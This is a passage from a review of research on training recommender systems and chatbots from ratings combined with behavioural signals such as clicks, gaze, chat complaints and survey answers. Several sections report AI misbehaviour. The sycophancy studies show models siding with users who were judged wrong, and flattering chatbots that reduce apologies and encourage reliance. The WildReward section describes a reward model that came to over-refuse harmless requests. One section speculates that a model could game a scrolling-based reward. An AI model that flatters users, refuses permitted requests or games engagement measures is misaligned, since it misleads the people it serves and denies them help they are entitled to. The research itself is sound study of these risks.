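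Simulated users also experience nothing outside the conversation, such as missing a flight, comparing notes with a friend or regretting a purchase a month later. El and Zou suggest that real people might punish invented facts because they can check them elsewhere, which would make the simulations too pessimistic. The simulations could also understate harm, because real users can become attached to a chatbot over months, while Williams and colleagues' conversations had only one or two rounds of feedback. When they tried up to ten rounds, training became too unstable to show much additional harm.

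Adding simulated clicks or return visits to these experiments would not settle whether behavioural data corrects errors in ratings. If one language model produced both the rating and the click, both would reflect that model's predictions of what a person likes. They could match far more closely than a real person's words and actions do, or differ only where the researchers had instructed the model to make them differ.

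## Tests on recorded data: does behaviour add to ratings?

Researchers can test whether behaviour adds to ratings without changing a live product. They record what people do and what they choose, hide some of the choices from a model, and see whether the behaviour helps the model predict the hidden choices. Unlike simulations, these tests can use real people, though the people react only to answers that already exist.

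### Mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. In another 641, they saw one answer at a time, scored it and compared it with the previous one. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

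The researchers turned each recording into measurements, such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these measurements and the lengths of the texts. Workers tended to prefer answers they spent longer on and read further. A model like this can fill in missing ratings, as YouTube's survey model does.

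For the side-by-side tasks, the researchers trained on four fifths of the data, predicted the choices in the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The chatbots were all fairly strong and the workers knew little about the topics, so the text alone gave few clues about which answer a worker would prefer. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%.

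A prediction that is right 64% of the time carries much less information than a rating, but a platform could collect far more predictions than ratings. Suppose the platform wants to estimate what share of users prefer one answer to another, and opinion is about evenly split. If prediction errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, it needs about $1/(2p-1)^2$ predictions of accuracy $p$ to match one rating. That is 13 predictions at 64% accuracy and 83 at 55.5%. If users rated 2% of comparisons, there would be 49 unrated comparisons for each rated one, and predictions for those 49 at 64% accuracy would add as much information as nearly four more ratings. Errors that many users share, such as those caused by lingering over a confusing answer, would not average out.

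The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues first trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 measurements it relied on most, so the choices they later used for testing had already influenced the selection. Without this step, accuracy was 60.7%, and a platform would need 22 predictions to match one rating. Selecting measurements separately within each training set might recover some of the difference.

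Part of the improvement may also come from switching to a random forest, since the text-only models were language models. Adding the selected measurements to ModernBERT, one of those language models, raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 59.0%.

Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, and the same person's tasks could appear in both the training and test data. Adding an input that identified choices by each of the five most active workers did not improve the forest's predictions, which suggests that it was not simply memorising their tastes. But people outside this group may read differently.

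The workers also knew they would have to choose between the answers, whereas most chatbot users see one answer and read it for their own purposes. The single-answer tasks are closer to ordinary use. On a balanced set of 248 cases from these tasks, the forest was 63% accurate in predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, compared with 52% for predictions from text. It explained only about 5% of the variation in the workers' scores from 1 to 5.

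### Training on predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers to 300 test questions on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Prediction accuracy | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
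| Text and mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | not applicable | 0.11 |

The headline gain of 0.35 comes from the forest that used mouse data without gaze, while the most accurate forest produced a gain of 0.19. The researchers suspect that the combined forest fitted noise in the webcam data. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through, so it would be less useful for short answers or on phones.

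Surprisingly, predicted choices worked better than the workers' real choices. One reason may be that the forest also produced confidence scores, and the researchers used a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. The real choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers trained on them with ordinary DPO. The comparison therefore doesn't show that behaviour is more informative than ratings. Because training on the real choices gained so little, the flawed selection of measurements is also unlikely to explain the 0.35.

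Every version of the training also taught the model to imitate the preferred answers, which came from much stronger chatbots. A control with randomly assigned preferences would have shown how much of each gain came from this imitation. When human judges compared answers to 30 questions, the mouse-and-gaze version of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored better than the same model before DPO. This check did not include the mouse-only version.

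### Complaints in chat logs

A user's next message can also show what was wrong with an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to label the axes of a chart was probably dissatisfied with the unlabelled version. Liu and colleagues looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, while the LMSYS conversations came from a website where people test and compare models.

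The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand for feedback, which included praise and several kinds of complaint, such as rephrased requests and requests for missing information. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 first follow-up messages contained feedback. To process more conversations, they used GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback.

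Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, either with or without access to the user's complaint. As a control, it also rewrote randomly chosen answers. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. The table shows the results for WildChat, as judged by GPT-4.

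| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer, more complex ones. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since rewrites of random answers produced nearly all of the improvement on MT-Bench. Across both collections, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four.

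The problem is probably that training pairs the improved answer with the user's original request and leaves out the complaint. A model trained on the chart example would learn to add labels nobody asked for. This could help when requests are vague, but Liu and colleagues suggest it could also make a model less faithful to detailed instructions.

### A reward model from conversations

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also used WildChat, but to train a reward model. In the paper's sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues found a much higher rate of feedback, probably because they defined it more broadly. The two teams also interpreted some messages in opposite ways. Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, while Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing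 information as a complaint.

After removing messages that remained neutral, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the three lower levels, then adds these probabilities to get a score:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method uses the order of the labels without assuming that the gaps between them are equal.

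The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model did best on tests of correctness. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a misleading style can make the wrong answer look better, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with a top score of 95.1%. It was also slightly worse than the best rival at predicting human preferences.

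These results show that conversations can supply much of the feedback developers usually buy from labellers. They don't show how much conversations add to labellers' ratings, because Peng and colleagues did not train a model on both. Their model was also built on Qwen3, which is newer than the language models behind most of the models they compared it with, so some of its advantage may come from Qwen3 rather than the feedback. A cleaner test would be to train three copies of the same base model, one on ratings, one on conversations and one on both.

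Peng and colleagues found that users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. They used a language model to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. In the smaller version of their reward model, this raised accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But when the request was harmless, accuracy at preferring a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The average of the two figures improved, but the model became too favourable to refusing some harmless requests.

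For a fixed amount of data, the reward model also did better when the examples came from ten times as many users. This is a reason to use chat logs even if each message is less reliable than a professional labeller's rating.

### Different lessons from one message

A single message may contain a correction, a personal preference and an unrelated request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separate these before training. They class part of a message as a fix, such as a factual correction, if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. A request for an analogy from cooking is a refinement, because an answer could be valid without one. They discard an unrelated request, such as one for a poem, because it gives no information about the earlier answer.

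The system adds two small sets of trainable weights to a language model. The first set learns fixes. The original model predicts each word of the logged answer given the correction, and the first set is trained to make the same predictions without it. The second set learns when to leave a draft alone and when to suggest a refinement, so a refinement that one user wanted doesn't automatically become the default for everyone.

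The researchers trained Ministral 3 14B on conversations from Peng and colleagues' dataset and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Its score rose from 65.9% to 69.7%. When fixes and refinements both changed the default behaviour, the score was 67.6%. When the system learned to suggest refinements without examples of leaving a draft alone, it scored 57.6%, well below the original model. This fits the explanation for Liu and colleagues' poor results on detailed requests, although the two teams used different models and tests.

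Li and colleagues also compared feedback in real conversations with feedback from simulated users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem and could be acted on. Such feedback appeared in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, and matching the types of task barely narrowed the gap. A method that learns well from simulated complaints may therefore do much worse with real users.

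### Copies and edits

Wang and colleagues tried to learn preferences from copying without treating every uncopied answer as a failure. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and it is the sort of answer that they would copy. If $q$ is the probability that they like it and $t$ the probability that they would copy an answer of this sort, then

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}.$$

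Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user likes an answer. If the user doesn't copy it, that chance falls to 32% for a factual question where $t$ is 80%, but only to 69% in a casual conversation where $t$ is 5%. The method estimates the initial chance and $t$ from the text and the record of copies, and uses them to decide how strongly each uncopied answer should count as a success or a failure.

The log shows only the product $qt$. A copying rate of 3.5% could mean that people like 70% of the answers and copy 5% of those they like, or that they like 7% and copy half of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but copies alone may not be enough to estimate them correctly. A few ratings for each type of question would help to distinguish the two cases.

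They report that the method learned accurate reward models, but they simulated the copying from datasets of explicit ratings. The experiment can therefore test how well the method recovers those ratings, but not whether real copying contains information that ratings lack.

Edits give more information about what a user wanted, because the user supplies a better version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) is a mainly theoretical analysis of several ways to learn from edits. Developers can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat it as preferred to the draft, or derive a reward from the changes.

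### Combining six kinds of feedback

Robotics researchers have tested combinations more directly, though with simulated people. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ten simulated environments, including robot walking and motorway driving. They generated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good situations were, and comparisons between such descriptions. All six are deliberate, so the experiment tests whether mixing signals helps in general rather than whether behavioural data adds to ratings.

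No feedback type was best for every robot. Descriptions generally worked well, but demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. The researchers then combined the six reward models, first by simple averaging and then by giving less weight to models whose predictions were uncertain. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type.

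Leaving out a poor type of feedback sometimes worked better than using every type. In preliminary trials with HalfCheetah, corrections were the least useful type, and every pair that excluded them did better than either of its types alone. The researchers could identify the weak type because, unlike chatbot developers, they knew the true reward.

These results may also be too favourable to combinations. The simulated people all either judged the robots by the true reward or demonstrated behaviour that experts had learned from it. Some tests added random errors, but none of the simulated people had a lasting preference for something harmful, so the experiment could not show what happens when several signals share the same bias.

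### When better predictions do not train better models

A reward model that predicts well on recorded data may not train a good policy. Metz and colleagues found little relationship between how closely a learned reward followed the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the match was close but the agents fell short of the experts. For a humanoid robot, some reward models with a much poorer match produced agents nearly as good as the experts.

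How developers use the reward model also matters. Peng and colleagues used theirs to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 20,000 prompts. Llama's average score across six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6 when it trained on a fixed set of answers it had written beforehand, but reached 62.6 when it wrote new answers throughout training. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, the second procedure reached 60.4. This is good evidence that feedback from conversations can improve a model, but the researchers did not try full reinforcement learning, which might have changed the model much more and led to over-optimisation.

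Chang and colleagues also trained their models briefly, with one pass through a few hundred comparisons. The models trained on mouse data wrote answers about 11% shorter than before, so they had not learned to hold readers' attention by padding. With more training, a model might learn to put its conclusion at the end, which would make people scroll further. The forest would score the extra scrolling as approval, because the workers in the original data had read further when they liked an answer.

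This problem could not appear in the original recordings, because nobody had trained those chatbots to make people scroll. The forest also needs mouse movements to score an answer, so developers would have to show people each new batch of answers. If they also asked some of those people for ratings, they could check whether scrolling still indicated approval.

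## Surveys, audits and interviews: where words and actions part

Surveys can show whether people are glad to see what a system has chosen for them based on their behaviour. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. They collected the data through a browser extension, so this audit did not need the company's logs, unlike the earlier study of Twitter's "See less often" button, which Milli also led.

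### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, 806 people in the United States installed the extension. It copied the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for them, while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds to people's own choice of whom to follow.

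Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order. They said whether a post was political, what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
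| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

If the answers followed bell curves, a random post from the algorithm would express more anger than a random recent post 63% of the time. People would want the algorithm's post more 52% of the time, but only 45% of the time if both posts were political. On other subjects, then, people presumably wanted the algorithm's posts more than the recent ones.

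The algorithm looked much better in usage data than in the survey. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running experiment in which users Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. An engineer who looked only at usage would call the algorithm a great success, while the survey suggests it was slightly better overall and worse on politics.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely to call the most widely seen posts "good for the world" and more likely to call them "bad for the world".

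Under models of inconsistent preferences, impulse would explain such gaps, but the survey also has weaknesses. Participants judged about twenty posts in a row, which is tiring and unlike scrolling. They were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. When GPT-4 judged the anger and hostility of the people who wrote the posts, the results went in the same direction, so these findings do not depend only on readers' impressions. GPT-4's judgments could not show whether participants really wanted the posts they said they wanted.

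### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They gave each post 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. The new feed contained each user's ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty, with ties broken at random.

Posts selected by users' stated preferences were less angry, partisan and hostile than those Twitter's algorithm chose, and they made people happier. But the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the other political side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on opponents as before. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political posts, compared with 11%), and ranking by stated preference reduced that exposure.

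The new feed also did not improve readers' opinions of their opponents. Readers felt about the same towards each side after reading it as after reading the posts the algorithm selected.

Survey answers therefore have their own bias, at least for anyone who thinks people should hear from the other political side. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than other kinds of favouritism. If so, a platform that added survey answers to clicks would reduce favouritism by race or religion but increase political favouritism.

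A small change avoided most of the drawback. With only three possible answers, many posts tie, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts. Suppose a user wants 14 of the 20 posts, and four of those 14 are hostile. A random choice of ten from the 14 would include about three hostile posts. Choosing the civil posts first would include none, and the user would still get ten posts they wanted. In the audit, this version greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

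The exercise used only about twenty posts per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by political opponents, which users might welcome. But it would have to predict most of the answers, whereas the researchers used real ones. With predictions as weak as those that platforms have reported, a live feed would probably achieve a smaller improvement.

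### How the question shapes the answer

Survey answers depend on the question. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several participants at a workshop had received quite different answers when they asked whether a post angered the user and whether it would anger people in general. The same happened with "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think the world would be better without it. A designer who trains on one of these questions is choosing whether to favour what viewers enjoy or what they think is good for others.

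Several platforms have also looked for survey wordings whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Such a question can help a platform justify showing certain posts less often. But the answers are poor evidence that the existing measures were right, because the platform would have dropped a question whose answers didn't match them.

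Most people also give high scores. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A mildly pleasant video may count as "worth your time" as easily as the best one a viewer has seen all month. YouTube has tried a scale that separates four degrees of approval, with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

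When most ratings are high, filtering by rating also has less effect. Suppose a platform counts watch time only on videos rated four stars or more, and those videos account for 90% of all watch time. The filter removes only a tenth of the total, so the ranking stays close to one based on watch time alone.

### Buttons that few people press

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users used any control over what they saw, apart from following accounts. One had raised that figure as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find and prompting people to use them. Even when few people use them, controls can provide useful information. Some platforms have found that negative feedback, such as closing a post, predicts quality or survey answers as well as likes and comments do.

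Low use of a setting is weak evidence of what people want. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If everyone who changed the setting preferred the alternative, the share who wanted hidden counts was between 0.72% and 35%. Those who kept the default may have had no opinion or never seen the setting.

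People who use a control may reverse their decision. Three of the 34 people whom Li and colleagues interviewed about Douyin, Xiaohongshu and similar apps had switched off personalised recommendations because they worried about privacy or about becoming addicted. All three found the unpersonalised feed dull and switched personalisation back on. One said he had used the app much less in the meantime and now appreciated how much time good recommendations saved him. A log of his behaviour would look the same whether he had come to value the recommendations or had given in to temptation.

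### Clicks as messages to the algorithm

Many of the people interviewed also used ordinary behaviour as a deliberate signal. Twenty of the 34 ignored or swiped past posts to influence their feeds, almost as many as the 21 who pressed "Not interested". Nineteen started searches and 14 clicked on posts for the same reason. One talked about topics loudly near the phone, hoping the app was listening.

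The method people chose depended on what they wanted to change. Li and colleagues counted 29 cases in which someone tried to get a more varied feed, and 24 of these involved behaviour such as searching for something new. People used a button in 10 of the 12 cases in which they tried to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts. A platform that learned only from buttons would therefore get much more information about which posts people object to than about when they want more variety.

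Some of these messages are easy to misread. One woman swiped past posts that didn't interest her but didn't press "Not interested", because she feared that too many presses would keep a post from people who needed it. Treating a missing press as approval would therefore misread her behaviour. Another person pressed the button to clear away repetitive posts and make room for niche ones, so it would also be wrong to treat every press as dislike.

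Users can also give feedback by staying away. Twelve people had stopped using an app for a while or moved to another when their feeds became stale, and one described this as letting the recommendation system "cool down". When such a user comes back, a retention measure counts the return as a success, even though the user had left because they were dissatisfied with the feed.

Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. In their framework, a system that misreads these messages has the wrong set. It treats a click as a choice between posts, when the person is choosing between future feeds. This matters for hybrid feedback because designers often use behaviour to check what people say. If someone clicks on a cooking video to get more cooking videos and then says in a survey that they want more, both signals are the same request, so one cannot independently confirm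 the other.

The 34 interviews can't show how common this is. Most of the interviewees were between 18 and 25, and they described their habits from memory. Many saw their feeds change after a search, though the response was sometimes slow or inaccurate. One interviewee had moved on from an anime series and searched for another, but the app kept showing her merchandise for the old series.

### Reports by organised groups

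Users also send signals to change what other people see. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2019 study which found that some Twitter users reported posts or accounts to help themselves or a cause. Because so few people report posts, a small group can have a large effect. If 10,000 people see a post and 0.1% of them report it, it gets ten reports. If 90 opponents of the author agree to report it too, the total rises to 100, and the post looks ten times as objectionable even though fewer than 1% of viewers joined the campaign.

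Some platforms cap the influence of reports. Others have explored using trust scores for users to help decide whether a report should immediately lower a post's ranking or send the post to a human reviewer. If the system in this example gave the 90 organised users a tenth of the normal weight, their reports would count as nine and the total would be 19. The platform must first identify the group, though, and people who share a sincere objection may look much like an organised group.

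A platform can also check who is objecting. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users were a good guide to which accounts posted low-quality material. A single faction would find it harder to imitate that pattern than to file many reports.

### Flattering answers and the wish to return

Ratings and behaviour can also agree and both be misleading. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this risk in chatbots that give advice about personal conflicts. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven language models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

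The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer that either defended or criticised their behaviour. The first of these also varied whether the answer sounded friendly or mechanical, and the second whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, preprint).

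The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering answer compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' answers | Imagined, style varied | Imagined, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

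Flattery raised quality ratings by 9–15% and reduced willingness to make amends by 10–28%. In the first experiment and the live chats, it also raised the stated likelihood of returning by 13%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the answer significantly changed people's judgements of the dispute.

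This evidence suggests that if a developer trained on both ratings and return visits, both signals would reward flattery. However, the experiments measured only whether people said they would return, so both measures came from the same questionnaire. Actual visits might follow the ratings less closely. In the live chats, the chatbot also received only one side of each story, and some participants may have been right to feel that they had done nothing wrong.

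Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a harsh one and left out a neutral one because people often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

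Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than participants who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their offline social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, neither ratings of the chatbot nor counts of visits would reveal it.

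### How much flattery people want

People seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest, how much money to give away and what share prices to forecast. Some decided alone, some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do, and the sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when their answer had consequences, though the evidence for this last result is weaker.

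The ordinary chatbot's bias did less damage than its wording might suggest. People who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it than people who decided alone, and their accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think users extracted useful information and took some flattery into account. Most of these decisions did not involve the participants' own quarrels, where people may find flattery harder to discount.

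Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that extra flattery did not raise approval. They gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the resulting chatbots. The two versions told to be agreeable scored about the same as the default. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored lower than the default on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. The instructions changed the chatbots' tone as well as their willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner.

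The number of exchanges hardly varied, from 3.28 with the most flattering version to 3.57 with the accurate one. Conversation length, used as a behavioural signal, would therefore not have offset the lower ratings for accuracy. This is a weak test because participants were paid and limited to seven exchanges per topic.

These results suggest that training on approval and return visits might produce about as much flattery as chatbots already offer. Even that amount can make answers less accurate. In a separate test by Naveed and Fain, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default version.

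## Live experiments on feeds and video platforms

Surveys can show that people are unhappy with their feeds. To find out whether using survey answers improves the feed, a platform has to change the ranking for some users and compare them with everyone else. Several platforms have published such tests. Ratings and viewing usually rose together, but most tests lasted about two weeks or less. In two of the few longer ones, the early result reversed.

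### YouTube's separate predictions

YouTube's 2019 ranking system follows a pattern that is now standard for video feeds. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a single neural network that predicts each viewer's engagement with a candidate video, such as whether they will click and how long they will watch, and their satisfaction, including how they would rate it. A formula then combines the predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tune by hand (Elfrink, 2019, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*).

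The network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction uses its own mixture of them. The satisfaction prediction can therefore use different information from the click prediction and still benefit from what the experts have learned from clicks. A separate component corrects for the effect of a video's position on clicks.

This design has a weakness when ratings are rare, because the experts learn from every signal at once. If clicks outnumber survey answers by thousands to one, the clicks largely determine what the experts learn.

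### How Kuaishou protects rare answers

Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. In January 2026, Li and colleagues at Kuaishou published EASQ, a method that reserves part of the ranking network for these answers.

The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" with one tap. It appears only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures that they have seen enough to judge, but videos they skip immediately get no ratings.

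Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a large table of numbers, $W_0$. EASQ uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to add a small adjustment to this table, formed by multiplying two thin tables, $B$ and $A$. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ contains a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ might contain only 16,000 between them. Only questionnaire answers train the adjustment.

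Let $h = W_0x$ be the main ranker's output at this layer and $\ell = BAx$ the adjustment. Two networks then build on these, one to rank videos and one to predict satisfaction. Their inputs are

$$h_{\text{main}} = h + \mathrm{sg}(\ell), \qquad h_{\text{sat}} = \mathrm{sg}(h) + \ell.$$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$, short for "stop gradient", passes a value forward but prevents training from changing the numbers that produced it. This lets the main ranker use what the adjustment has learned from questionnaires without training on clicks overwriting it. It also lets the satisfaction network use the main ranker's information about viewers and videos without a few unusual questionnaire answers destabilising the ranker.

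Up to this point, the answers reach the main ranker only as an extra input. EASQ also trains the ranker's scores directly with a loss modelled on DPO. For a pair of videos where the questionnaires favour one over the other, let $\Delta_{\text{main}}$ be the main ranker's score for the favoured video minus its score for the other, on a logarithmic scale, and $\Delta_{\text{sat}}$ the same difference in the satisfaction network. The loss is

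$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{main}} - \Delta_{\text{sat}})\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

To reduce it, the main ranker has to raise the favoured video's score relative to the other's. The correction is stronger when the satisfaction network also scores that video higher. If the main ranker scores the two equally, the correction is about 22% stronger when $\Delta_{\text{sat}}$ is 2 than when it is −2. An answer that fits the pattern of other answers therefore has somewhat more effect than a surprising one.

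In ordinary DPO, the reference is a frozen copy of an earlier model. Li and colleagues use the satisfaction network instead because viewers' tastes change and a frozen reference would soon be out of date. The platform ranks videos by the main ranker's score alone.

Engineers using EASQ still have to choose two weights, because its full objective adds the satisfaction network's loss and the DPO-style loss to the behavioural loss. Increasing the weight on the DPO-style loss improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The best weight on the satisfaction loss differed between the two parts of the platform where the researchers tested it.

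On recorded questionnaire data, EASQ put a video the viewer favoured at the top of the list 47.7% of the time in one setting and 51.1% in the other. The best competing method, which predicts missing questionnaire answers, did so 46.9% and 48.1% of the time. When the researchers removed parts of EASQ one at a time, performance fell most without the LoRA adjustment.

### Seven days of results

Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic. The control group kept the existing ranker.

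| Change compared with the existing ranker | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Shares | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Someone who normally watches for 100 minutes would watch for about half a minute more. The improvement in satisfaction is also small, but it didn't reduce viewing time, which is what a designer of hybrid feedback would hope for.

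The test can't show how much of the improvement came from the questionnaires. EASQ gave the ranker extra parameters as well as extra data, and the control group had neither. A third group with the extra parameters but no questionnaire data would have separated the two effects. The researchers also trained the ranker on the same question they used to measure success, so it may have learned what makes people tap "Satisfied" without making them more satisfied in other ways.

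Seven days is too short to establish a lasting benefit. People may enjoy a change because it is new, and a week gives them little time to tire of it or drop the app. The ranker controlled only 5.1% of traffic, so video makers had almost no reason to respond to it. After a full launch, they would benefit from making whatever it ranks highly.

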